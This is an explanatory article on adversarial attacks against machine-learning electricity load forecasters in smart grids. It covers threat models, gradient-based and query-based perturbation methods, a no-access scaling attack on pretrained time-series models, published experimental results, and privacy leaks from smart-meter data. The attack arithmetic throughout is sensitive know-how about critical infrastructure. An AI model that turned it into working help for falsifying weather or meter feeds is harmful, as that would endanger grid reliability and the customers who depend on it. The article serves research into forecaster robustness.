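# Adversarial Perturbations of Load Forecasts in Smart Grids and the Internet of Things, and Their Effects on Privacy

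## Load forecasts, the data they use and who could alter it

A load forecast is an estimate of how much electricity a grid's customers will use at some later time, most often for each hour of the next day. ("Load" is the industry's word for demand.) Grids store little electricity, so operators must match generation to demand from minute to minute. Because a large thermal power plant may need many hours to start, operators use the forecast to decide a day ahead which plants will run.

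Load forecasters are often neural networks or other machine-learning models. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to such a model's input, chosen with the model in mind, that can push the output far from the truth. Computer scientists worked out how to produce these perturbations for image classifiers around 2013, and power engineers took up related questions a few years later. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) compares how forecasting models hold up when someone falsifies their data. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) presents attacks that assume very little about the attacker's abilities. These attacks, like the others in this literature, are simulations.

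Load forecasters can also affect privacy. Their data come increasingly from meters in people's homes, and both the readings and the models trained on them can reveal information about the residents.

### What goes in and what comes out

PJM, the US grid operator serving all or parts of thirteen eastern states and Washington, D.C., lists the inputs to its seven-day load forecast in training slides (PJM, 2020). The calendar inputs are the season, day of the week, hour and any holiday. The weather inputs are temperature, cloud cover, wind and humidity. PJM also uses measured load, records of similar earlier days and an estimate of rooftop solar output, which reduces what the grid has to deliver. Holidays need their own flag because they break the usual pattern. A PJM meteorologist remarks in *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* that Thanksgiving resembles no other day of the year.

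Written as a formula, a load forecaster is a function

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(\text{past load},\ \text{weather},\ \text{calendar})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted demand and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers first train the model. They feed it years of past inputs, compare its outputs with the demand that meters actually recorded, and let an algorithm adjust $\theta$ until the gap is small. After that they hold $\theta$ fixed, at least until the next round of training. Each day's fresh inputs go in, and a demand figure for each coming hour comes out.

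In practice, a single model rarely determines the final forecast. By 2023 PJM was running 15 models and forecasting ten zones separately, according to slides from PJM (2023), and its dispatchers changed the resulting forecast by hand throughout their shifts. By contrast, a typical attack simulation perturbs the inputs of a single model and includes no dispatcher who could overrule a strange forecast.

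PJM uses the forecast to choose which plants will run the next day (called unit commitment), to balance generation against load during the day, and to decide when owners may take plants and lines out of service for maintenance. The US Department of Energy (2021) has warned that compromised weather or load data could leave a grid short of reserves or cause its plants to run uneconomically.

### Measuring the error

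Forecasters usually report accuracy as the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each hour, take the gap between forecast and actual demand, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and divide by actual demand. Then average over all $n$ hours:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{y_t}$$

At a demand of 8,000 megawatts (MW), a 1.5% error is 120 MW, about the output of one modest gas turbine. An error of that size is realistic for a good model. Chen and colleagues trained load forecasters on Swiss data, where demand ranged from roughly 6,500 to 9,500 MW. Before any attack, these forecasters had a MAPE of 1.51% to 1.68%, or a typical error of about 100 to 160 MW.

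MAPE hides two things an attacker would care about. It drops the sign of the error, so a forecast 120 MW too high scores the same as one 120 MW too low, though the consequences differ greatly. It is also an average, so it can hide a large error in a single hour. A forecast that is perfect for 23 hours and 20% wrong at the evening peak has a daily MAPE of about 0.8%, which is lower than that of the Swiss models on an ordinary day.

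### The path of the data

Calendar inputs are safe from tampering, since the operator knows what day it is. The risk to past load data depends on the area the forecast covers. For a whole region, the data comes mostly from equipment that operators and utilities run themselves at power plants, at substations and on the lines between neighbouring grids. Forecasts for a neighbourhood, a building or a battery owner depend much more on smart meters, which record consumption at short intervals and send it to the utility, and on other Internet of Things sensors.

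*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this second path in three layers. Meters and sensors at the edge report to a local control centre, which combines their readings and runs the load forecaster. The forecasts then go to virtual power plants, companies that pool many small batteries, solar panels and flexible loads and trade them on the wholesale market as if they were one plant. A false reading from a meter or sensor can therefore lead to a bad market order. The meters and sensors are also the hardest equipment to protect. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT-Integrated Smart Grids* (2025), a review, points to their mixed hardware, wireless links and limited computing power, and contrasts them with older control systems that had fewer points of entry. Meters sit on customers' premises, and many of the other sensors belong to the customers.

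Grid operators have less control over weather data than over any other forecast input, because the data usually come from outside companies. PJM buys weather forecasts from three vendors and takes a weighted average, adjusting the weights according to each vendor's performance. Averaging gives some protection, since with equal weights a 6°F error from one vendor shifts the average by only 2°F. But commercial forecasts tend to draw on the same public weather models and stations, so an error in one of those sources could affect all three vendors.

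Researchers mostly attack the weather inputs because these are more exposed than a forecaster's other data. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) alters only the weather inputs for this reason, and notes that most earlier work does the same. *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power-grid models by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), describes the online service that supplies a forecaster's weather data as an easy access point.

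Weather data can also go wrong at the sensor. In April 2026 an anonymous bettor on the prediction market Polymarket staked $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64°F one day, and made $21,398 when a device at Charles de Gaulle Airport registered a sudden spike that no other station in the area recorded. The French weather service filed a complaint about possible tampering, and police were investigating, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The suspected motive was the bet, and nobody has linked the episode to the grid. But it suggests that someone may be able to alter an official temperature reading with a hairdryer, which was one explanation weather watchers proposed.

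### What meter readings disclose

A stranger can learn little about a household from its monthly electricity bill, but a good deal from readings taken every half hour or every few minutes. Consumption rises when people get up and falls when they leave for work or go to bed, so a few weeks of data show a household's routine, and several days of flat consumption suggest that the home is empty. Readings at finer intervals also reveal individual appliances, because a kettle draws a large, steady load for a few minutes while a refrigerator switches on and off around the clock. Engineers use this separation of a household's total consumption into its appliances, called non-intrusive load monitoring, for useful purposes such as energy advice. Others could use it to learn that someone has started working nights or that a new baby has changed the household's sleep. Attackers may not need the readings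 themselves. Membership inference, for instance, uses a trained model's behaviour to work out whether particular data went into its training.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers use a threat model to set out their assumptions about an attacker's aim, knowledge and powers. Every result about attacks on load forecasters depends on its threat model, so two papers may report very different damage only because they assumed different attackers.

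An attacker's simplest aim is to make the forecast too high or too low. Agah and colleagues note that overestimates cause operators to start generators they do not need, while underestimates can lead to load shedding, where operators cut off some customers because supply cannot meet demand. An attacker may also want a forecast of a particular shape. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), which deals with electricity prices instead of demand, compares an attack that pushes the forecast towards a mirrored price profile with one that only tries to make it wrong. The second attack produced errors two to three times larger, but someone who wants to mislead a factory about when power will be cheap might still prefer the first. For virtual power plants, Shi and colleagues imagine an attacker who shifts readings gradually to bias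 market bids without triggering an alarm.

Much of the standard vocabulary for adversarial attacks comes from image recognition, where an attack succeeds if it changes a label, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit". Load forecasts have no labels, so success is a matter of degree and depends on how many megawatts the attack shifts the forecast, in which direction and at what hour.

Attackers may know everything about a forecasting model or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. Few outsiders could know this much, but researchers study this case to test a system against the worst possible adversary, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most query the model, that is, submit inputs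 and read the predictions.

Papers apply these labels inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call an attacker black-box if they gather past load and weather data and build a substitute for the real model. Agah and colleagues liken the same approach to a white-box attack. Under NIST's definitions it would be gray-box, because the attacker has partial knowledge. A description of what the attacker has is therefore more useful than the label.

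NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they use only a system's normal interfaces. This reasoning fits a commercial model that anyone can reach over the internet, but it applies less clearly to a grid operator's in-house forecaster, since outsiders can see a published forecast without being able to submit many trial inputs.

What the attacker can change is the perturbation budget, the limit on the size or number of alterations. Chen and colleagues consider limits on the number of altered values, on the average change and on the largest change. The choice makes a real difference. Take a day's worth of 24 hourly temperatures:

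- A limit of 4°F on each value lets the attacker shift all 24, each by up to 4°F.
- A limit of ten altered values leaves 14 of them untouched, and may or may not cap the size of the ten changes.
- A limit of 1°F on the average change allows 24 degrees in total, which the attacker could spend as 4°F on each of the six hours around the evening peak.

The budget approximates the largest change that an operator would fail to notice. A temperature forecast that is off by a few degrees looks like an ordinary bad forecast, whereas one off by thirty would prompt the operator to check it. Researchers usually assume this limit rather than measure it. In the price-forecasting study, for example, the researchers plotted the altered inputs at several strengths and chose the largest they thought could still go unnoticed.

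### Evasion, poisoning and false data injection

An evasion attack alters the inputs of a model already in use and leaves the model itself alone. In the standard formulation, which Agah and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The perturbation $\delta$ must stay within the budget. In forecasting, the correct answer is tomorrow's demand, which nobody knows yet. An attacker can therefore ignore $y$ and choose the $\delta$ that makes the forecast $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ as high or as low as possible, depending on the effect they want.

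A poisoning attack comes earlier. It alters the data used to train the model or, in schemes such as federated learning where many participants train a model jointly, the updates that participants send. This corrupts the parameters $\theta$, so the model forecasts badly even from unaltered inputs. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoning than on evasion in power grids, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption looks weak for load forecasting, because operators retrain their models as new data arrive. A falsified meter reading can distort tomorrow's forecast as an input and later corrupt the retrained model as a training example.

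Both differ from false data injection against state estimation, an older attack on power systems. State estimation computes the most plausible current condition of the grid from thousands of noisy measurements of power flows and voltages. In the simplified textbook version, the measurements $z$ depend on the true state $x$ through a known matrix $H$, which encodes the layout of the network, plus noise: $z = Hx + e$. Measurements that disagree with the physics leave a large residual, and the operator discards them. The attacker passes this check by adding a false vector of the form $Hc$. Since $Hx + Hc = H(x + c)$, the altered measurements fit the physics as well as the originals did, but they indicate a false state, $x + c$. To do this, the attacker has to know a good deal about $H$ and control the right set of sensors.

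If altering a weather feed is enough to distort a load forecast, an attacker needs neither the network layout nor access to the grid's own sensors. False forecasts are also harder to detect than false power-flow data, because demand follows no equation as strict as the laws of power flow. Operators therefore have no exact consistency test for a forecast and can't compare it with actual demand until the forecast hour arrives.

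Papers on forecasting often use a broader term, data integrity attack, for any insertion of false data. *Forecasting* (2020), a wide survey of forecasting methods, lists the usual templates: scaling the numbers up or down, adding a ramp or a pulse, scattering random errors, or laying a smooth curve over the series. It reports that widely used load forecasting models give unreliable results when such attacks are large. An adversarial perturbation differs because the attacker computes it against the model or a substitute, so it can do damage while staying small.

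## How small input changes move a load forecast

Changing each of a day's 24 hourly temperatures by one degree can leave a load forecast unchanged or move it by hundreds of megawatts, depending on which temperatures go up and which go down. The reason is easiest to see in a linear forecaster, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Linear models are still used as benchmarks in load forecasting. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) uses one of the best known, Tao's vanilla benchmark, a regression on temperature and other variables.

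### The arithmetic of a linear forecaster

Write the forecast as

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. If the inputs are temperatures, each weight is a number of megawatts per degree. When an attacker changes input $i$ by $\delta_i$, the forecast moves by

$$\Delta\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

Suppose the perturbation budget allows each input to change by at most $e$. An attacker who wants the highest possible forecast can treat the inputs one at a time, because the terms of the sum do not interact. Where the weight is positive, the attacker raises the input by $e$, and where it is negative, lowers it by $e$. Each term then contributes $e|w_i|$, the most it can, so the worst case is

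$$\max \Delta\hat{y} = e \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Reversing every change moves the forecast the same distance down.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by $e$. Most of the contributions cancel. The average movement is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$e\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2}$$

Take 24 hourly temperatures, each with a weight of 10 MW per °F, half of them positive and half negative. Three perturbations, each of which changes every temperature by exactly 1°F, have very different effects:

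- Raising all 24 temperatures adds 120 MW and removes 120 MW, so the forecast does not move.
- Random ups and downs move it by about $10 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 49$ MW.
- Ups and downs that match the signs of the weights move it by $24 \times 10 = 240$ MW.

With a budget of 4°F, the last two figures become 196 MW in the random case and 960 MW in the aligned case. These errors are about 2.5% and 12% of the 8,000 MW demand.

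When the weights are equal in size, the aligned perturbation moves the forecast $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the random one, or about 5 times as far for 24 inputs. A forecaster that takes 24 temperatures from each of ten cities has 240 inputs, which raises the factor to about 15. Adding inputs often makes a forecaster more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more small changes to align.

Temperature weights with mixed signs are normal in practice. Demand rises with temperature when people run air conditioning and falls with it when they run heating, so a plot of load against temperature is roughly V-shaped. Triebe (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, found that the temperature at the bottom of the V varies with the hour of the day. High daytime temperatures added to the load through cooling, and low night, morning and evening temperatures added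 to it through heating. So on a warm spring day, a forecaster may reasonably give a positive weight to the afternoon temperature and a negative one to the temperature before dawn.

Training can also produce weights with mixed signs. The temperatures at 3 pm and 4 pm are nearly always close together, so past data barely constrain how a model divides weight between them. A model with weights of +5 and +5 makes almost the same forecasts on ordinary days as one with +30 and −20. But a well-chosen 1°F change to each temperature moves the first model's forecast by 10 MW and the second's by 50 MW. Two forecasters can therefore have the same MAPE and very different worst cases. Ordinary weather errors rarely expose the difference, because a forecast that is too warm at 3 pm is usually too warm at 4 pm.

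The attacker's best choice depends on how the changes are limited. If the limit is on how many values may change, the attacker alters those with the largest weights. In the example, changing ten temperatures by 1°F each shifts the forecast by 100 MW. If the limit is on the average change, the attacker puts the entire change into the value with the largest weight, though a 24°F error at one hour would be easy to spot.

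A real forecast also has many outputs, usually one for each hour ahead, and a perturbation that raises the evening forecast may lower the morning one. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analyze a linear version of a recent forecaster, in which a matrix $H$ turns past readings into forecasts. If the budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to 1, the largest possible error, measured the same way across the forecast hours, is the largest singular value of $H$, which is the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch an input.

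They also show that the error bound can grow exponentially with the length of the history the model uses, or with how far ahead it forecasts, if the model's dynamics are unstable. A state-space model of this kind carries an internal state forward from hour to hour, and unstable dynamics make a small disturbance to that state grow with each step. They tested this by attacking simple linear predictors trained on a noisy sine wave, and the error rose steadily with both history length and forecast horizon.

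### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for the 3 pm temperature. Near any particular input, though, most networks behave almost linearly:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The slopes $g_i$ together form the gradient, which takes the place of the weights. The slopes differ from day to day, so the one for a given hour's temperature might be negative in January and positive in July. The software that trains a network already computes gradients with respect to the parameters, and it can compute them with respect to the inputs just as easily.

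The one-step attack applies the linear result directly. To raise the forecast, it sets

$$\delta = e \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

so that every input moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the output. To lower the forecast, it uses the opposite signs. This is the fast gradient sign method, which power researchers borrowed from image recognition.

Its weakness is that the slopes hold only near the starting point. On a cool day, one degree of warming might reduce heating, while four degrees might start to bring on air conditioning. The iterated version therefore takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

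$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{[-e,\,e]}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(g(x+\delta^{(k)})\right)\right)$$

Clipping projects the changed input back into the budget. With a budget of 4°F and steps of 1.5°F, three steps in the same direction would move a temperature 4.5°F from its true value, and clipping reduces that difference to 4°F. Other kinds of budget need other projections. If only ten values may change, for example, the attacker can keep the ten largest changes and undo the rest. This method is usually called projected gradient descent when the search starts from a random point inside the budget. The random start makes the search less likely to get stuck.

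How much the repetition helps varies. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) compares the two attacks on a neural forecaster of household electricity use, measuring root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. At the smallest perturbation size, the error was about 10% higher under the iterated attack than under the one-step attack (0.129 against 0.117). At the largest size, five times bigger, it was about 22% higher (0.458 against 0.375). A widening gap would be expected if the slopes change more over longer distances. But in *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (2025), a test on a forecaster of water demand, the iterated attack had an advantage at the smaller perturbation sizes, and by the largest size the two attacks were raising the average error at a similar rate.

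Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case. A gradient search can stop at a perturbation that no small step improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. If such an attack has little effect on a forecaster, the forecaster may be robust, or the search may have failed. An exact search is possible for piecewise linear networks. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) uses one for an attack that makes inputs unavailable instead of altering them.

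### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker needs the gradient, or at least its signs, but an outsider lacks the model parameters to compute it. Researchers have proposed two main ways to overcome this.

An attacker can train a substitute forecaster on past load and weather data, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the resulting perturbation also misleads the real forecaster. Researchers call this transfer. In an early example, *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018) used a substitute to attack a neural forecaster for a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. The forecasts worsened while the altered inputs stayed close to the originals.

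In the linear example, a substitute need not be very good because the one-step attack depends only on the signs. If the substitute gets 18 of the 24 signs right, the changes to those 18 temperatures move the forecast 180 MW in the intended direction, and the changes to the other six move it back 60 MW. The net change of 120 MW is half the worst case and more than twice what random changes usually achieve.

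Two models that forecast load for the same region probably share many signs, since both learned how demand depends on weather. Any competent model will forecast more heating demand on a colder January night. Signs that come from accidents of training, like the split between 3 pm and 4 pm, are less likely to match unless the models share training data and design. This account is only plausible, and Chen, Tan and Zhang, in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, describe the theory of transfer as an open question.

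The other way is to estimate the gradient by querying the real forecaster. The attacker raises one input slightly, records the forecast, lowers the same input by the same amount, records the forecast again and divides the difference by the distance:

$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x + h\,u_i) - f(x - h\,u_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $u_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With 24 temperatures, estimating one gradient takes 48 queries, and ten steps of the iterated attack take 480. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) describes a cruder approach, which is to try many random perturbations and keep the worst. In the 24-temperature example, the worst of 1,000 random perturbations would typically move the forecast by 140 to 160 MW, while the estimated gradient achieves the full 240 MW after 48 queries.

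All of this depends on being able to query the forecaster with arbitrary inputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, which applies sparse weather attacks to the planning of repairs after an outage, justifies this assumption by citing forecasting services that run on cloud platforms. Shi and colleagues also assume query access, though an attacker may be unable to query a grid operator's in-house model.

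### The Swiss experiment of 2019

The best-known test of these methods on load forecasting is now several years old, and so are the models it used. Chen, Tan and Zhang took hourly demand for the whole of Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017, together with day-ahead weather forecasts for major cities such as Zurich, Basel and Lucerne. They trained three kinds of neural network on 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. The feed-forward network takes in all its inputs at once. The recurrent network works through them hour by hour and carries a summary forward, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent design that retains older information better. The attacker could change temperatures only, each by up to 4°F. The figures are MAPE:

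| Forecaster | Unaltered inputs | Attack through a substitute | Attack with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Errors grew six- to eightfold. At a demand of 8,000 MW, an error of 9% to 13% is 720 to 1,040 MW. Estimated gradients worked better than the substitute against all three models, as expected, since they come from the real forecaster. In a second paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that the estimated-gradient attack did about as much damage to the recurrent network's forecasts as a white-box attack.

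Even when limited to temperature changes of 1°F, the attack through a substitute moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, and with a 5°F limit by more than 1,200 MW. A linear model's forecast would have shifted five times as far with the 5°F limit, so the network's response seems to flatten as the temperatures move further from their true values. Chen, Tan and Zhang then fed the false forecasts into a simulated power system, where some of the low ones led to load shedding.

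Attacks that pushed the forecast down generally caused larger errors than attacks that pushed it up. A linear forecaster would shift equally far in both directions, since reversing every input change reverses the shift. MAPE does not favour a direction either, since it ignores the sign of an error. The remaining explanations are the network's curvature and any bias it had before the attack. Because of the curvature, four degrees of warming need not have the opposite effect to four degrees of cooling, especially near the bottom of the V-shaped curve of load against temperature. Bias matters because a downward push adds to the error of a forecast that is already low, while an upward push first cancels it. A forecast that starts 1.5% low and then moves by 10% of demand ends up either 11.5% low or 8.5% high. The paper reports the difference but does not identify its cause.

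Several assumptions helped the attacker. The substitute learned from exactly the same data as the real forecaster, and Chen, Tan and Zhang acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. The attacker also knew which of the three kinds of network to imitate. Chen, Tan and Zhang allowed "a limited number" of queries for estimating gradients but did not give the number. The number needed grows with the number of inputs, and five cities with 24 temperatures each would need 240 queries per step. The attacker also controlled the only weather feed. If the forecaster used an equal average of three vendors' weather forecasts, an attacker who controlled one of them would do only a third of the damage in the linear case.

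One limit worked against the attacker, who could not touch the record of past load, although the forecasters relied on it as well.

### Newer forecasters

Tests published in 2026 use more modern models, and most alter past consumption instead of weather. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, identify a flaw in earlier attacks. If a model forecasts every hour from the last 96 hours of readings, Tuesday's 3 pm reading goes into 96 successive forecasts. An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each forecast will usually assign that reading a different false value each time, but someone falsifying a meter can report only one value for Tuesday at 3 pm.

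They therefore require one consistent change for each hour. Their method adds up the gradients from all the forecasts that use a given reading, then moves the reading in the direction of the total, over ten steps. They tested it on hourly electricity consumption, forecasting 96 hours ahead and allowing each reading to change by up to 10%. For comparison, they ran older attacks and picked at random one of the conflicting changes those attacks proposed for each hour. Of the four forecasters, FreTS uses plain feed-forward layers, SegRNN is recurrent, TimesNet is convolutional (it slides small filters along the series), and iTransformer uses the transformer design behind large language models. The table gives mean squared error before the attack and the percentage rise afterwards. In the last column, the named model served as the substitute and the rise is averaged over the other three.

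| Forecaster | Error before attack | One-step attack | Consistent attack by Su and colleagues | Consistent attack, transferred to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 0.195 | +8.8% | +15.5% | +10.9% |
| SegRNN | 0.206 | +8.3% | +14.8% | +11.4% |
| TimesNet | 0.259 | +6.6% | +24.2% | +5.6% |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | +8.7% | +55.6% | +4.1% |

iTransformer had the lowest error on clean data, but the attack harmed it most, raising its error to 0.240, which was worse than that of FreTS or SegRNN. Perturbations computed on iTransformer had little effect on the other models, while those computed on the two plainer designs transferred best. An outsider without access to the real model would therefore have done far less damage than the white-box column suggests.

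These rises are much smaller than the Swiss ones, but the two sets of results measure different things. Forecasting four days ahead from consumption alone is harder than forecasting one day ahead with weather data, so the errors are larger before any attack and an attack can multiply them less. The consistency rule also greatly limits what an attacker can change. The rule probably matters less for weather feeds, because a vendor's forecast of tomorrow's 3 pm temperature can legitimately change from one update to the next.

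Other attacks alter only selected time steps. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a small convolutional network that forecasts household power use one minute ahead. They used minute-by-minute data from one home and from 25 houses around Austin, Texas, and assumed full knowledge of the model. Altering fewer than 10% of time steps, they raised the error by a factor of up to 2.42. That figure covers only the altered steps, so the effect on the whole day's forecasts would be much smaller. Their claim that the attack targets steps where the model is most confident is also doubtful, because the rule selects the steps with the widest prediction intervals, which they say widen when demand is volatile. The attack may succeed partly because those steps were already hard to forecast.

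An attacker may not need to control every meter. In *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) simulated a distribution network whose load forecaster combines readings from many smart meters. Their white-box attack degraded the forecasts while controlling only some of the meters. The timing of the changes also matters. For pretrained forecasters, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports that the readings closest to the forecast period tend to be the most vulnerable.

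### Comparison with random noise

A large error after an attack proves little by itself, because the forecaster might be so fragile that any 4°F error in its temperature input would ruin it. Ordinary weather forecast errors would then be a bigger problem than attacks. Random noise of the same size would be a natural control, but load forecasting studies seldom include it, and Chen, Tan and Zhang report no such test. Their test inputs were weather forecasts, which presumably contained ordinary errors, yet MAPE without an attack stayed below 1.7%. This suggests that their forecaster can tolerate ordinary errors.

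Su and colleagues compare their method with eight other attacks. None is plain noise, but one is a fair stand-in for it. That attack searches for harmful perturbations by trial and error, without gradients. After random picking made its changes consistent, each forecaster's error on the electricity data was the same to three decimals whether the search had targeted that forecaster or a different one, so the perturbations seem to have kept nothing specific to any model. On average they raised the mean squared error by 0.0%, compared with 25.7% for the consistent attack with the same 10% budget.

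This fits the linear arithmetic. An operator who tests a forecaster by adding random errors to its inputs mainly measures how well those errors cancel. The test gives some indication of how the forecaster handles faulty sensors and bad weather forecasts, but it can make the forecaster look safe when a directed change of the same size would move the forecast several times as far.

### Simpler forecasters and forecasters without weather

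A forecaster that uses no weather data is immune to false temperatures, but it depends more heavily on past readings. The linear model shows what to expect. Suppose an attacker may change each past reading by up to 10%:

- A forecaster that copies the same hour last week has a single weight of 1, so its forecast can move by at most 10%.
- A forecaster that averages the same hour over the last four weeks has four weights of 0.25, and its limit is again 10%.
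- A forecaster that continues the latest trend might use 1.5 times last week's value minus 0.5 times the value from the week before. If demand was the same in both weeks, raising the newer reading and lowering the older one moves the forecast by 20%.

In general, the sum of a forecaster's absolute weights determines how much it can magnify a perturbation. Plain averages do not magnify it, but models that use differences and trends do, and people often choose those models because they can follow a trend.

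A forecaster whose weights add up to about 1 is easy to move even if it doesn't magnify input changes. If every recent reading rises by 10%, the forecast also rises by about 10%. Anand and Pappas use this in an attack that needs neither the model's parameters nor any queries. They multiply all the recent readings by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the level that would set off an alarm. They tested the attack on a state-space model that forecasts one customer's consumption 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours, with a mean absolute percentage error of 6.53% without the attack.

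The scaling attack caused at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent with a very small step size, which is a weak baseline. With a moderate step size, the gradient method did about as well as the scaling attack. The calculation also uses the demand that will actually occur, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Still, the result is the opposite of the temperature example, where a uniform change did nothing and the attacker needed to know the signs. When a forecaster extrapolates from past consumption, a uniform change is effective, and an outsider can guess it.

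Few studies directly test simple load forecasters against evasion attacks, which alter the inputs at forecast time. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* instead poisons the training data of Tao's vanilla benchmark, raising or lowering randomly chosen load values by a set percentage. This shows how well a regression withstands corrupted training data, but little about how it responds to inputs altered at forecast time. The sum of absolute weights is a better guide to that response, and for a linear model anyone who has the weights can calculate it exactly without running an attack or a search.

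## Perturbed inputs to pretrained time-series models

Most of the load forecasters in the last section learned from data about the place they were forecasting. Developers train a pretrained time-series model, usually called a time series foundation model, once on a huge collection of series about sales, traffic, weather, energy and other subjects. A utility can then give it recent load readings and get a forecast without first training it on local data. The first such models, Lag-Llama and Google's TimesFM, date from late 2023, according to *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026).

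### Forecasting an unfamiliar series

The model first rescales the readings, usually by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A house drawing 2 kW and a country drawing 8,000 MW then give numbers in the same range. Next it turns the readings into tokens, the units it processes. TimesFM cuts the series into patches of consecutive readings. The original Chronos, from Amazon, rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of values, so a week of load becomes a string of symbols, like words in a sentence. A transformer then predicts what follows. TimesFM predicts the next patch, adds it to the series and repeats, while the first Moirai, from Salesforce, predicts the whole period at once. Finally the model reverses the rescaling.

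*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports that TimesFM was trained on 100 billion time points. Training on that scale teaches a model common patterns in time series, such as 24-hour cycles. The model then uses the readings supplied with each request, called the context, to infer which patterns apply to the series it is forecasting. Altered readings can therefore mislead the model about the pattern of demand as well as its current level. A conventional forecaster learns much of the pattern from its training data, which an evasion attack does not alter.

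Rescaling also leaves these models open to the uniform scaling attack described in the last section. If every reading in the context is 10% too high, the average and standard deviation are too, so the rescaled readings don't change. Reversing the rescaling then raises the forecast by 10%, whatever the model's parameters are, provided the model rescales this way and uses only past load as input.

### Renting a model or running it locally

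Pretrained time-series models can beat forecasters trained for the specific task. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, forecast day-ahead load in New England and California from historical data. Without any training on those regions, Chronos-2 had a MAPE of 3.44% in New England and 2.72% in California. The best of four models trained on each region's data had 4.02% and 3.08%. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which covers 54 energy datasets, also ranks Chronos-2 first and argues that such models save development and maintenance work.

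A utility can use a pretrained time-series model through a paid service or download one and run it itself. Nixtla's TimeGPT is available only through a paid interface, for which Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, paid $99 a month for 10,000 requests. The customer needs no special hardware or machine-learning staff but has to send its load data to an outside company. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai are free to download, and Simeone (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and two other models for load forecasting. A utility that runs its own copy keeps household readings in-house and can fine-tune the model (continue training it) on local data.

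The choice also changes what an attacker knows. Anyone can download TimesFM's parameters, so if a utility uses the public version unchanged, the attacker has the forecaster and lacks only the input data. If the utility fine-tunes the model, the public version is only a substitute, though probably a close one. With a paid service, the parameters stay secret, but an attacker can subscribe and query the same model.

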